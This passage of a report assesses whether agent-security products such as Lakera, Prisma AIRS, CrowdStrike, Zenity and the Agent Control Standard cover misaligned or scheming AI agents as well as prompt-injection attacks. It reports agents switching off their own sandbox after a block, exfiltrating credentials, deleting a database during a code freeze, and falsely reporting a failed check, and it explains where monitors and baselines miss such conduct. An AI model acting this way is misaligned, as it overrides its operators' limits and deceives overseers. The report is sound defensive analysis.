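Willison explains that withholding external communication is harder than it sounds. An agent can pass information out by loading an image from the web or by showing the user a link to click. Closing every such channel is equally difficult for both threats, and a company that manages it gains some protection against both.

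The rule also covers only data theft. An agent can pay the wrong account or delete a database without any private data leaving the company. This limits the rule's usefulness against attackers too, and Willison doesn't present it as a complete defence.

### Enforcement outside the model

Defences against attack also cover misalignment when a policy forbids the harmful act and the model can't influence whatever enforces the policy. Both conditions are hard to meet in practice.

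Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example of a control that meets them. An agent can't leak a password that is never in its sandbox (the restricted environment it runs in), whether the risk comes from a careless user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected way to finish its task. Anthropic lists "model misbehavior" as one of three types of risk, alongside user misuse and external attackers. It says it designed the virtual machine for one of its products, Claude Cowork, partly in case Claude behaves in a misaligned way. On the grades used here, that counts as a defence against open misalignment.

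An exercise inside the company shows why enforcement has to be outside the model. A researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the model's built-in defences could not recognise it as foreign. Only controls on the environment, such as blocking the outgoing connection, would have worked. A misaligned model would be hard to catch for much the same reason, since its harmful actions wouldn't follow from any suspicious text.

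The enforcement also has to withstand the model's attempts to get around it. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, cites a case in which Claude Code switched off its own sandbox after the sandbox blocked a command. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because the virtual machine offers too many places to attack.

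A hijacked agent could try the same escapes, so this weakness isn't specific to misalignment. But an attacker first has to get hostile text to the agent, while a misaligned model is present in every session. A company that expects attacks to be rare may accept a weaker barrier than it would if it thought its own agent was misaligned.

### Controls that rely on what the agent reports

Some controls outside the model rely on information from it. Suppose the payment software in the invoice example requires the agent to fill in a field saying that the account check succeeded, instead of querying the account-checking service itself. This version would probably stop the openly misaligned agent, which admits that the check failed. The scheming agent would fill in the field falsely, and the $40,000 would go out. The two versions might look identical on a product page.

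Human approval can have the same weakness. If the approval screen shows the agent's own summary of the payment, the reviewer can check only what the agent reports. Reviewers also may not check carefully, since Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. A screen that showed the bank's and the checking service's records would be better, if reviewers read it.

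CoSAI recommends logs that the agent can't write to and that outsiders can check for any alteration. Like OWASP's signed logs, these expose a false entry only if other software also records what happened.

### Harm through permitted actions

A control can work as designed and still allow harm if the agent has permission to take the harmful action. CoSAI describes an Australian case in which a consumer's agent, trying to book a gym class, cancelled a stranger's reservation. Nobody had asked the agent to cancel it, but the booking system let any caller cancel any reservation. CoSAI calls this a failure of "authority, not containment" and recommends permissions that specify whose reservation an agent may change, as well as which function it may call.

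Attackers can exploit the same kind of gap. In a case that a third party reported to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file made Claude Cowork upload a user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox blocked most outside addresses but had to allow Anthropic's, which the product needs to run. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's access token. The fix should also stop a misaligned model from using someone else's account, although Anthropic had only an attack in mind when it found the problem.

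*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured how much harm gets through in this way. In tests with two small open models behind a rule-based monitor, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded with the smaller model and 12 of 156 with the larger one. Every successful attack involved the same task, in which the agent used a permitted action to submit false content. The monitor's rules therefore determined which attacks could succeed, and the model affected only how often they did. This supports the industry's argument well, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. But the tests used prompt injection, and a model already disposed to submit false content might do so far more often than one that an attacker had to manipulate.

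The paper recommends asking a person to approve content that the monitor can't judge, with the request triggered when untrusted data has influenced the action. This trigger makes sense against injection, but a misaligned model could write false content without reading anything untrusted. A system that relied on this trigger alone would not request approval in that case.

Better policies would shrink the gap, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why they are hard to write. A formal policy needs precise terms and a fixed list of possible actions, but agents can combine tools in ways that nobody anticipated, and the meaning of instructions such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on context. The paper calls for software that translates such instructions into enforceable rules and verifies the result. It acknowledges that any automatic check of the translation will be uncertain,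 because ordinary language is ambiguous.

The company needs other ways to handle whatever the policy misses, and here it matters again whether the cause is an attacker or a misaligned model. If its threat model mentions only attackers, the company will screen incoming documents, which does nothing about a misaligned model, and it won't independently check the agent's results.

### Where compromise and misalignment differ

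CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment and national security, says that many of the same detection and mitigation tools apply to compromised and misaligned systems, and that the two may behave alike in practice. But it also says that misalignment can arise in training without any adversary, and that it may get worse as systems become more capable.

One of its examples is an agent that researchers trained to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went right. A more skilled version of this agent would reach the wrong place more reliably. The agent had looked fine throughout training because going right always led to the coin.

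CNAS also describes models that help develop other models. A misaligned model in this role could write training data that reinforces its own tendencies, or overlook problems when it evaluates its successor. Limits on access would do little to prevent this, because the model's assigned job is to write data and evaluate models.

Limits on access may also weaken over time. CNAS reports growing pressure to relax them, because a capable system is more useful with more data and authority. A company that justifies its limits only by the danger of attackers may loosen them once its model becomes good at resisting prompt injection, perhaps without realizing that the limits also protected it against misalignment.

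Researchers have separately studied how to use models that may be deliberately subversive. CNAS wants national security agencies to test for this possibility by assuming that the model is working against its operators. Testers would get the model's access, such as the ability to read and send email, and look for ways to do harm that the controls miss. The tests of CaMeL and the four open-source agents start instead with an outsider trying to influence the agent. An ordinary company could run a small version of CNAS's test by giving someone the invoice agent's tools and permissions and asking them to get $40,000 into the wrong account without the finance team noticing.

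## Products that filter text and limit access

Most companies that want to protect an agent will buy a product, often a guardrail or an identity product, rather than build their own version of CaMeL. A guardrail is a filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as harmful. An identity product gives an agent its own account and controls what that account can do.

Manuals are better evidence than advertising of what these products cover. A vendor can promise general protection against rogue agents on a sales page, but its manual has to list the detectors a customer can turn on and the data each one needs.

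Two guardrail products have public manuals detailed enough to follow step by step: Lakera Guard, which the security company Check Point now sells as AI Guardrails, and Prisma AIRS from Palo Alto Networks. Because vendors revise these manuals often, this section gives the dates of the versions it uses. Lakera's manual is mainly cited as it stood between 26 October and 24 November 2026, with two pages from June that show what has changed. The Prisma AIRS pages date from January to August 2026.

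There is less evidence on identity products. It consists of the access controls that the same two vendors describe, developer guidance from Microsoft, and articles by Auth0, which Okta owns. The findings below do not cover the dedicated identity products for agents that Okta, SailPoint and Microsoft sell, or Cisco's guardrail, AI Defense.

### What the filters receive

A Lakera customer sets up the software that runs its agent to send a copy of the conversation to the filter at every step. Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations* lists the detectors that can run on each part:

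| Part of the conversation | Detectors available |
|---|---|
| The company's instructions to the agent | None, because the filter treats them as trusted |
| Messages from users | Prompt attacks, harmful content, data leaks, malicious links, the customer's own rules |
| What the model writes | The same |
| What tools return | The same |
| Tool calls the model makes | Data leaks, dangerous actions, a list of allowed or forbidden tools |
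| Descriptions of the tools | Prompt attacks |

In the invoice example, the filter would receive the PDF as a tool result and check it for hidden instructions. The instruction to the bank would be a tool call. The filter would not screen the company's order to leave no invoice overdue.

Lakera's filter raises alerts only about the latest exchange and uses earlier ones as context. Lakera expects the customer to have screened the earlier exchanges, so coverage depends on the customer calling the filter at every step. Customers can write their own rules in plain language, but those rules don't run on tool calls. So a rule about unconfirmed bank accounts could apply to what the agent writes, but not to the tool call that makes the payment.

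Prisma AIRS works similarly. The customer's software sends prompts and responses to a scanning service. Palo Alto Networks' *Detect MCP Threats* extends the scanning to tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. The scan can cover a tool's description, what the agent sends it and what it returns.

Some newer integrations cover less. Palo Alto Networks' August *New Features* (2026) describes integrations with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex that send each employee's prompt to Prisma AIRS before the model processes it. This check can keep hostile prompts, and company secrets pasted in by employees, from reaching the model. But it runs before the agent acts, so it can't detect a model that misbehaves afterwards.

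### What happens on a match

Lakera's filter reports what it finds to the customer's software, which determines the response. The software might, for example, block the interaction or log it for investigation, according to Lakera's *Introduction to AI Agent Security*. Customers can start in a mode that only records detections, then switch to one that acts on them.

Customers also choose how confident a detector must be before it reports a match. Lakera's *AI Guardrails* describes four levels, from "lenient", with very few false alarms, to "paranoid", with very few missed threats. The default is "paranoid", so new customers can expect many false alarms until they change the level.

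For dangerous actions, the filter can also return written guidance for the agent. In one of Lakera's examples, the guidance is to finish the task without sending data outside the company, or to ask the user to confirm the destination. This seems useful for an agent that has made a mistake, but it works only if the agent follows the guidance, so with a misaligned agent the company would have to rely on blocking the action.

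Prisma AIRS lets the customer set most detectors to allow or block. It categorizes any match as "malicious", which can be confusing. In an example from Palo Alto Networks' *Use Cases*, someone asks about the last touchdown in a football game, and the model replies with the salary of a man called John Smith. The scan returns "malicious" because the supplied text about the game doesn't support the answer. A security team therefore can't treat the number of "malicious" results as the number of attacks.

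### Which threats the manuals list

Palo Alto Networks' *Defend*, the configuration guide for Prisma AIRS, lists detectors for prompt injection, toxic content, forbidden topics, malicious code, malicious links, sensitive data, database queries and unsupported answers. It also lists a setting called AI Agent Protection.

Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agent Security for Low-Code/No-Code Platforms* describes that setting as a prompt injection detection service. It looks for attempts to extract descriptions of an agent's tools, make the agent call a tool directly, or alter its long-term memory. All three begin with someone trying to manipulate the agent, so the setting doesn't cover a misaligned agent. The two threats on the MCP page also involve outsiders. An adversary could tamper with a tool's description, and attackers or malware could find credentials in a readable file.

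Lakera's manual also focuses on attackers. According to the manual, anyone who can write can attack a language model, so language models have far more potential attackers than ordinary software. Lakera reports having a database of tens of millions of attack data points, which grows by roughly 100,000 entries a day. The database probably helps Lakera's filter recognise new prompt injections. A similar collection for misaligned agents would be hard to build because there are few confirmed cases.

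Cisco uses "misaligned", but in a narrower sense. Its *AI security reference architectures*, a guide for developers, not a manual for AI Defense, lists "a misaligned model (for example, through fine-tuning)" among the common threats to chatbots. Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's own data. Cisco warns that it can break a model's built-in safeguards, and advises developers to test a model before choosing it and again after fine-tuning.

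Cisco considers a chatbot aligned if it responds politely, stays on its task and disengages gracefully when a user provokes it. The tests Cisco recommends could show that a model has become easier to abuse, but they would not necessarily show that it has unintended aims of its own.

### Harmful actions without hostile input

Both guardrail products nevertheless have detectors that can respond when nobody has attacked the agent. The clearest example is Lakera's Dangerous Deviation detector, which was in public beta in November 2026. Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense* describes it as detecting dangerous actions outside the agent's mandate "whatever the cause: manipulation, hallucination, or overreach".

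The detector flags a tool call only if two conditions hold. The first is that the action is dangerous, which currently means one of three things:

- sending or saving sensitive data somewhere unauthorised
- expanding access, for example by sharing a file publicly or granting administrator rights
- deleting or wiping lasting resources, such as a database

The second condition is that nothing in the messages from the user or the company justifies the action. Instructions in a document or a tool's reply never count as justification. The agent's own writing doesn't count either, so a misaligned agent can't authorise its own action by explaining it.

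In Lakera's worked example, a customer asks a shop's support agent about an order, and the agent tries to export customer records to an outside email address. The detector flags the tool call even though the conversation contains no hostile text. A backdoored model or one that made a strange mistake could produce the same conversation, and the detector can flag the call without identifying the cause.

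Lakera's test includes hijacked agents, unlike the US agencies' definition of a control incident. Including them makes sense for a product that has to stop an action within moments, because the cause can be investigated later.

The three danger types leave a lot out. The Replit agent that deleted a database during a code freeze, after the user had told it to change nothing, would fit the third type. But the agent in the Five Eyes guide that disabled security updates to keep a system running would not clearly fit any of them, and neither would an agent that paid the wrong supplier.

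When the product launched in June, Lakera's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026) described an Off-Task Action detector, which flagged tool calls inconsistent with what the user wanted. By November the manual listed Dangerous Deviation in its place, and a call that is merely off-topic no longer triggers an alert. Lakera's example of a harmless off-topic call is an agent loading a branding theme while checking an order.

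The new version presumably produces fewer false alarms, but it also depends more on Lakera's list of dangers, so it may miss unintended actions that the June version would have flagged. Neither version seems well suited to catching the invoice agent's wrong payment, because the company told the agent to pay invoices.

Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS has two relevant detectors, though its manual doesn't connect either with misalignment. One restricts the kinds of database query a model can generate. In the company's example, a user asks to move a customer to Mars, and the model writes a query that changes the customer's city. The scan finds no prompt injection in the request but blocks the query anyway, because the settings forbid updates.

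This rule is stricter than Lakera's detector because it blocks a change even when the user asked for it. It therefore works the same way whether the query came from a user, an attacker or the model's own aims. But a company whose agent has to update its database can't use the rule to separate good updates from bad ones.

The other detector, which caught the answer about John Smith's salary, looks for factual claims that are missing from, or contradict, a text that the customer supplies. Palo Alto Networks presents it as a defence against hallucination. In principle, a company could supply the account-checking service's reply and use the detector to compare the invoice agent's report with it. If the agent reported that a failed check had succeeded, its report would contradict the reply.

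That would be a useful check for scheming, but the company would have to think of it and set it up. The company would also have to get the reply directly from the checking service, and according to the manual, the detector doesn't work with scans of MCP tools.

Other vendors also describe filters that judge actions. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, says that its AI Guard blocks actions that appear "unsafe or out of scope". Runlayer offers a tool that follows an agent throughout a session. The tool allows a powerful operation if it matches the user's intent, but not if the agent goes outside the task and takes it on its own initiative. Runlayer calls the second case "genuine misalignment" but introduces the tool as a way to catch attacks. A buyer who read only the introduction might not realise that the tool also covers an agent nobody has attacked.

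### How Lakera divides the OWASP list

Palo Alto Networks and Lakera both relate their products to OWASP's Top 10 for agents, but in different levels of detail. Palo Alto Networks' blog post *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) claims that the company's products cover all ten risks and gives a table of measures for four of them. Rogue Agents is not among the four, perhaps only for lack of space.

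Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage* is more useful because it goes through every entry and separates what the product does from what it leaves to the customer. For Rogue Agents, it lists the Dangerous Deviation detector and controls on tools. It also says the product can find "unknown, unmanaged, and over-privileged agents", but that the customer is responsible for governance and for taking agents out of service.

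This gives "rogue agent" another meaning. An unmanaged agent is a problem because someone in the company set it up and nobody is responsible for it, though it may behave perfectly well. A customer could use Lakera's inventory to find every such agent and still not know whether any of them was misaligned.

Lakera lists the Dangerous Deviation detector as part of its defense against four other entries, including goal hijacking, tool misuse and unexpected code execution. This is reasonable because the detector ignores the cause of the behavior. Lakera's coverage of Rogue Agents depends heavily on this one detector, which is in beta and covers three types of danger.

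### Accounts and permissions

Identity products check which agent is making a request and whether it has permission, rather than whether some text or action looks harmful, as a guardrail does. An identity product usually registers the agent, gives it credentials, checks its permissions, gets human approval for some actions, and revokes its access when necessary.

**Registration.** A company first has to know which agents it has. Check Point's product builds an inventory of agents and their tools by connecting to platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. Lakera's *AI Agent Security Evaluation*, a June guide for prospective buyers, advises them to compare this inventory with the agents they believe they have. It says that unexpected agents usually indicate gaps in ownership, which are the fault of careless owners rather than attackers.

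**Credentials.** An agent needs a way to prove its identity to other software, such as a digital key. Lakera flags agents that have no authentication, use fixed credentials or run with the credentials of whoever built them. Fixed credentials are more dangerous if stolen because they keep working. The OpenID Foundation pointed out to NIST that borrowed credentials make it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent did something. Lakera only reports these problems and leaves identity management to the customer.

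**Permission checks.** Lakera's Tool Allow/Deny List checks every tool call that the customer sends to the filter. If the customer has forbidden a tool, the filter flags any call to it, whatever the call contains. Lakera says the result is deterministic, which would make this control easier to test than a detector that relies on a model's judgment. But the list applies to whole tools, so it can forbid the invoice agent to make any payments but can't allow payments only to confirmed accounts.

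The database rules in Prisma AIRS are somewhat finer, since a customer can allow an agent to read records but not to create, change or delete them. They still don't limit whose records the agent can read. CoSAI recommended that kind of limit after an agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking. Such a limit usually has to be built into the booking or payment system.

**Human approval.** Lakera lists approval gates among the customer's responsibilities. In its guidance for agent developers, Microsoft suggests giving more scrutiny to actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or sending email, and to actions that affect many things at once. By that standard, a $40,000 bank transfer should probably need a person's approval.

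The revocable credentials that Auth0 recommended help only once somebody has noticed a problem. If several agents share one set of credentials, the company may hesitate to revoke them because that would stop every agent using them.

### Whose misuse the access controls address

Much of this material is about careless owners, who give agents too much access or forget about them, and thieves who could exploit those mistakes. Less of it is about the agent itself, and that part usually doesn't discuss the agent's aims.

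Palo Alto Networks describes a clear case of an agent misusing access without an outside attacker. A customer support agent reuses an administrator's access token from an earlier job to open restricted personnel files. The example doesn't say why the agent did it. The company suggests finding excessive permissions, recommending narrower ones and recording every action. In its separate example of an invoice agent, an outside attacker tricks the agent into emailing sensitive documents.

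In an article on rogue agents, Auth0 warns that an agent's decisions can drift from what its operator intended. It attributes misalignment to the difficulty of stating a goal that can't be gamed or misinterpreted, and one of its examples is an agent told to maximise user engagement. This explicitly describes misalignment without an attacker, a broader view than in Auth0's article on identity, which attributed rogue behaviour to bad data reaching the agent.

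The explanation attributes the problem mainly to the operator's instructions. That fits the invoice agent, which was told to leave nothing overdue. It fits less well if the model acquired an unwanted aim in training, since the operator could then have a problem even with perfect instructions.

Microsoft treats the model with more suspicion. Its guidance tells developers to give the highest trust only to their own instructions, and to treat user messages, tool replies and everything the model writes as untrusted. It includes the model's output because the model is "an external system". The guidance doesn't mention misalignment, but a developer who followed it would check the model's output whether or not the model was misaligned.

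Lakera's filter screens users' messages for attacks but lets them justify a dangerous action, whereas Microsoft classes them as untrusted. This difference matters most for an agent that serves the public. An invoice agent that works alone from an inbox, by contrast, may have no user in the conversation, so its standing instructions have to determine which actions are justified.

### The $40,000 payment

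The table shows what would have to be true for each kind of product to prevent the invoice agent's wrong payment. The guardrail is Lakera's. The identity control is the one Auth0 recommends, an individual account with limited permissions.

| Cause | Guardrail assumes that | Identity control assumes that |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attack | The filter recognises the hidden text as an instruction | The agent's permissions exclude the thief's account |
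| Backdoored model | A wrong payment counts as a dangerous action | The agent's permissions exclude the accomplice's account |
| Open misalignment | A wrong payment counts as dangerous, or the agent writes beforehand that the account check failed | The agent's permissions exclude the old account |
| Scheming | A wrong payment counts as dangerous | The agent's permissions exclude the old account |

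Only the first assumption about the guardrail matches something Lakera clearly says its product does. Wrong payments are not among the three danger types. The filter's data leak detector recognises bank account numbers in tool calls, but correct payments contain them too, so a match would not distinguish a wrong payment from a correct one.

In the openly misaligned case, the customer could write its own rule to flag any message in which the agent says that an account check has failed. This would work only if the agent said so before it paid, which the scheming agent, by definition, would not do.

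The assumption for the identity control is almost the same in every row. The agent logs in under its own name each time and has permission to make payments. Whether the $40,000 leaves the bank depends on how narrowly the company has defined that permission, for the reasons given in the discussion of security designs.

A company could combine the two products. The guardrail would catch many hostile invoices before the agent acted on them, and the permissions would limit the damage from any that the guardrail missed. For the other three causes, nearly all the protection would come from the permissions.

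### Published detection rates

Most of the published figures concern prompt injection. Lakera created a benchmark called PINT (Prompt Injection Test) to compare products that detect it. Lakera says the benchmark has 3,007 English inputs, including known attacks, attacks from the company's own collection, harmless text that resembles an attack, and long documents. According to Lakera's published results, Lakera Guard scored 98.0964% on 12 June 2024.

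That is a good score, but the company that sells Lakera Guard also designed the test. The company says it never trains the product directly on the test's inputs. Those inputs include harmless text as well as attacks, so the score is not just the share of attacks that the filter caught. The score is also two and a half years old, and both the product and the attacks have changed since.

Other figures suggest more false alarms. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* reports that Lakera Guard wrongly flagged 12.4% of the requests in NotInject, a set of legitimate requests that look like attacks, and 17.4% of a broader set of legitimate prompts from the WildGuard collection. Constellation Network sells a competing filter, for which it reports rates of 2.06% and 1.03%. It says the Lakera figures come from independent academic papers.

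Lakera reports a far lower false-positive rate, typically below 0.5% at production scale for customers who have calibrated the product, but it doesn't name a test set. These claims could all be true, because NotInject is deliberately difficult, Lakera's default settings are deliberately strict, and a calibrated filter should raise fewer false alarms on a company's ordinary traffic. A buyer would learn more by running the filter on its own data, as Lakera recommends.

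Lakera's November page on the Dangerous Deviation detector gives a false-positive rate below 0.5%, but Lakera gave the same figure in June, when the product had the Off-Task Action detector instead. The figure therefore probably describes the company's filters in general rather than this detector. A false-positive rate also doesn't measure how many dangerous actions a detector catches. Lakera says it has set the Dangerous Deviation detector to avoid false alarms, even if that means missing some marginal cases.

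The three test sets consist of text that a filter has to classify as hostile or harmless. No agent acts in them, so they include no cases of an uncompromised model doing something harmful. A product could get a perfect score on all three without having a detector for misaligned actions.

A first test of such a detector would be fairly easy to run. It doesn't require a misaligned model, because the filter's only input is a record of the conversation. A tester can write a conversation by hand, add a harmful tool call that nothing in the conversation justifies, and check whether the filter flags it.

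Lakera's guide for buyers recommended a similar test in June. The buyer sets up a conversation on one topic, adds a clearly unrelated tool call, and confirms that the filter flags it but passes a relevant call. This needs no prompt injection, so it tests how the filter responds to an unprompted action.

But such a test shows only that the filter recognises the cases the tester thought of. A misaligned agent might take harmful actions that are much closer to its assigned task than an obviously unrelated call. To estimate how often the filter would catch such actions, testers would need records of real agents that misbehaved, or of models in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. They would also need to publish the share of harmful actions the filter caught alongside its false-alarm rate.

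### Grades for the products

The table leaves out Datadog and Runlayer, which appear above only as further examples of filters that judge actions. It also leaves out Cisco's guide, which is not about a particular product. The grades for Auth0 are less reliable than the others because they are based on articles rather than a manual.

| Product | Outside attack | Backdoored model | Open misalignment | Scheming |
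|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard, now Check Point AI Guardrails | Tested, on prompt injection | Named, as model poisoning | Defended, in beta, for three types of danger | Not named |
| Prisma AIRS runtime filters | Defended | Not named | Not named, though the database rules would apply | Not named |
| Auth0's identity controls | Defended | Not graded | Named | Named, but only for compromised agents |

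Lakera's grade on open misalignment is slightly generous, because its manual refers to "overreach" and not to misaligned aims. Still, the manual explicitly assigns a detector to harmful actions that an agent takes without being manipulated. Prisma AIRS's grade may understate its usefulness, since a rule that blocks all database updates also blocks a misaligned model's updates.

Palo Alto Networks also offers scans of model files, separate from the runtime filters in the table. According to its August update, the scan records list the rule a model violated and the path of the affected file. These records could help a customer find dangerous code in a file, but they are not evidence that the scan can find hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model, such as a backdoor.

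Manuals can omit features or fall behind the product. For example, the June configuration guide for Prisma AIRS says the check for unsupported answers works only in English, while the developer page from August lists eight languages. Palo Alto Networks may have added languages in between, or one of the pages may be wrong. A grade of "not named" therefore means only that the documentation doesn't mention the threat, and the product may still address it.

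The opposite error is also possible, because a vendor can describe a detector that works badly. Check Point's customers can reduce that risk by testing the Dangerous Deviation detector on their own agents' records before they let it block anything. They would still have to decide how to handle harmful actions outside its three danger types, such as improper payments by an agent that pays suppliers.

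## Products that monitor agents and test models

Guardrails check messages and tool calls one at a time, whereas monitoring products record what an agent does and search that record for problems. Testing firms put a model in a contrived situation and report how it behaves. Neither monitoring nor testing relies on hostile text being present, so these products are the most likely to detect a misaligned model.

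### What monitoring products record

The security company CrowdStrike sells a monitoring product called AI detection and response, or AIDR. Its *AIDR Overview* describes "collectors", software that gathers prompts, responses and details such as the user, device and application. A collector can run in a browser, in the customer's own application, at a network gateway or alongside an agent such as Claude Code. The customer chooses which of eleven detectors to run on this data.

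Four of the detectors look for signs of an outside attack: malicious prompts, known malicious addresses, tampered tool descriptions, and odd characters that can disguise an injection. The other seven look for content such as passwords, personal data or competitors' names. None looks for an agent doing something its operator didn't want, and the overview describes no baseline of normal behaviour.

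When a detector finds a match, the product can report it, redact the text or flag the request as blocked. How a block is enforced depends on the collector. If the customer has connected its own application, that application determines what happens next, according to CrowdStrike's *Get Started with AIDR for Agents*. The log marks a request as "allowed" if it broke no policy, so the invoice agent's $40,000 payment would probably appear as allowed whatever its cause.

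CrowdStrike has defined the category more broadly than this, as covering threats "targeting and originating from AI systems". A misaligned model would count as a threat originating from an AI system. Falcon Guardian, the successor that CrowdStrike (2026) announced in September, comes closer to covering one. It links an agent's prompts and tool calls to what the computer did afterwards, so a security team can compare what someone asked the agent to do with what happened. The record of what the computer did doesn't come from the model, so an analyst could find out if an agent deleted a file and reported that it hadn't.

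This would be less useful for the invoice agent, because the account check and the payment happen on other companies' servers. A record from the agent's own computer may show that the agent contacted the checking service, but not the service's reply. The company would also need the service's records.

Zenity, a company that specialises in AI agents, divides each run into steps. Its *AI Detection & Response* lists these steps as user messages, agent replies, data retrieval, tool calls, triggers and requests between agents. Zenity keeps the time, user, agent and type of each step for three months. It doesn't store message text or the details of tool calls, which investigators fetch from the original platform as needed. This protects privacy, but the number of the account that the invoice agent paid would be in the platform's records, not Zenity's.

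Zenity maps its detection rules to OWASP's list for language models, in which Trend Micro found no entry for misalignment in 2024, and to MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues attackers' techniques. But two of its detectors can apply even when there is no attacker. "Intent Breaking" covers agent behaviour that "deviates from the user's request", much like the Off-Task Action detector that Lakera has since replaced. The other covers destructive actions such as deletions and permission changes.

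A language model makes these judgments in the background to avoid slowing the agent down, so an alert may arrive after the agent has acted. That is often soon enough to restore a deleted file, but it may be too late to recover a bank transfer.

### Baselines of normal behaviour

Software for finding insider threats usually learns what each employee normally does and raises an alert when someone does something different. For example, an accountant who has never opened the engineering files might trigger an alert by downloading all of them. Exabeam, which sells this kind of software, now applies the same approach to AI agents.

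Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics* describes reconstructing activity from the user through the agent to other systems, and checking whether the agent's behaviour "deviates from established baselines". The new detections include prompt injection, guardrail violations, unusual sequences of tool calls and "autonomous decision patterns". The last two could detect a misaligned agent if its behaviour changes.

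A simple baseline shows why that condition matters. The software counts some kind of event each week during a learning period and calculates the average, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the count usually varies. It then scores each later week's count, x, as:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A score above 3, say, triggers an alert. Suppose the invoice agent makes 200 payments a week, and since its first day about 2% of them have gone to accounts that failed the check. That averages four a week, with a standard deviation of about two. Another week with four such payments scores zero and triggers no alert.

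Now suppose that the agent made no such payments during the learning period and that an attacker then hijacked it. Four in one week after that would stand out. The same payments don't stand out when the model was misaligned from its first day, because its baseline already includes them.

Comparing the agent with other agents may not help either, because a company's invoice agents will probably share the same tendencies if they all run on the same model. The company needs a standard that didn't come from the agents, such as a written rule against paying an invoice after a failed check, or records from the employees who used to do the job. Zenity has some rules of this kind. A customer can list the outside domains to which agents may send information, and sending it to any other domain triggers a detection from the first day.

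Baselines could still catch misalignment that appears later, for instance after a developer updates the model. But in *Runtime AI Analytics*, an article for Zenity, Wise writes that unusual behaviour can reflect a legitimate release, a new task or a fault as easily as an attack. Wise does not list a model with aims of its own among these possible causes.

Zenity does use the word "misalignment" elsewhere, but for a gradual process. Wise's *AI Intent Detection* describes small shifts in memory, permissions or context that build up into a serious problem. Durutlic's *SOC Detection for AI Agents That Surface Hidden Risk Fast* likewise calls unsafe drift "the core problem" and recommends baselines to catch it early. Drift is a real danger for agents that run for months, but it does not describe an agent that was already misaligned when the company installed it.

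Limiting the cost of monitoring can make the problem worse. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a first layer of cheap statistical detectors that pick out unusual sessions and filter out many of the ordinary ones. This is a sensible way to handle a large volume of logs, but it also seems to mean that behaviour that has always been present will get less attention than new behaviour.

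### Who responds, and what they look for

Someone has to interpret the alerts. Zenity gives the customer's security team the evidence for each finding and suggestions for investigating it, and lets the customer automate some responses. It also warns that an anomaly isn't always a threat. Wise similarly says that the signals can help a team decide where to look but don't show "what an agent intended".

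CrowdStrike promises more with a service announced for the third quarter of 2026, in which its own analysts will "assess agent intent" and separate legitimate activity from malicious behaviour. A person reading a full record might well notice a misaligned agent that no detector had flagged. However, CrowdStrike mostly describes this work as finding adversaries who manipulate or abuse agents. An analyst who expects an intruder and finds none might close the case even if the agent is misaligned.

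CrowdStrike, Zenity and Exabeam list no detector specifically for an agent that conceals its aims. The Future of Life Institute, in its reply to NIST, claimed that a misaligned agent with legitimate access would be "entirely invisible to conventional detection mechanisms". That is plausible for detectors that look for hostile text or a change in behaviour, but too strong for monitoring in general, since Exabeam and Falcon Guardian both gather records from systems other than the agent. A customer could compare those records with the agent's reports, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend, but would have to know that the comparison was worth making.

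### Guardian agents and the Agent Control Standard

Some vendors sell guardian agents, which watch other agents and can block their actions. A guardian agent is often built on an AI model, but it can be ordinary software that applies fixed rules.

The Agent Control Standard is a draft specification for connecting a guardian to an agent. Montenegro (2026), in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, reports that it began inside Zenity, whose chief technology officer helped create it. Version 0.1.0 went public on 27 May 2026. It has since become part of OWASP's project on generative AI security (OWASP, *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*).

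The standard calls the two parties the Observed Agent and the Guardian Agent. They communicate through hooks, which are points where the software hosting the agent stops and consults the guardian. In outline, the *Agent Control Standard* works like this:

1. When a session starts, the host and the guardian agree on which hooks and optional features they both support.
2. Before a tool call, the host sends the guardian the details of the call and the context.
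3. The guardian replies with one of five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer.
4. The host adds the step to a log in which each entry is mathematically chained to the earlier ones, so that later changes show.

The draft defines 16 hooks, but a minimal version needs only six. They cover the start and end of a session, the message or event that starts the agent, each tool call, each tool's result and the agent's response. The draft recommends a hook for writing to memory but doesn't require one. The minimal log's chain has to cover information about each step, but it can leave out the full content of the request, which for the invoice agent includes the account number. An optional audit profile adds the full content to the chain.

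*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) lists the threats the standard is meant to address: prompt injection, agents changing identity as they move between tools, silently swapped components, and uncontrolled writing to memory. Fogel, who works at Pillar Security, a founding contributor, doesn't mention a misaligned model. But the host runs the hook, so the model can't choose whether to consult the guardian. This makes the design useful against a misaligned model as well as a hijacked one, as long as the agent can't change the host.

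OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, a closely matching specification, gives examples of what a guardian might do. The guardian refuses a search for employees' social security numbers and an order for 1,000 images that exceeds a $50 cost limit. When an agent requests the whole customer table, the guardian cuts the query down to the names and ID numbers of 100 customers. Each decision depends on the action and not on the agent's reasons for it.

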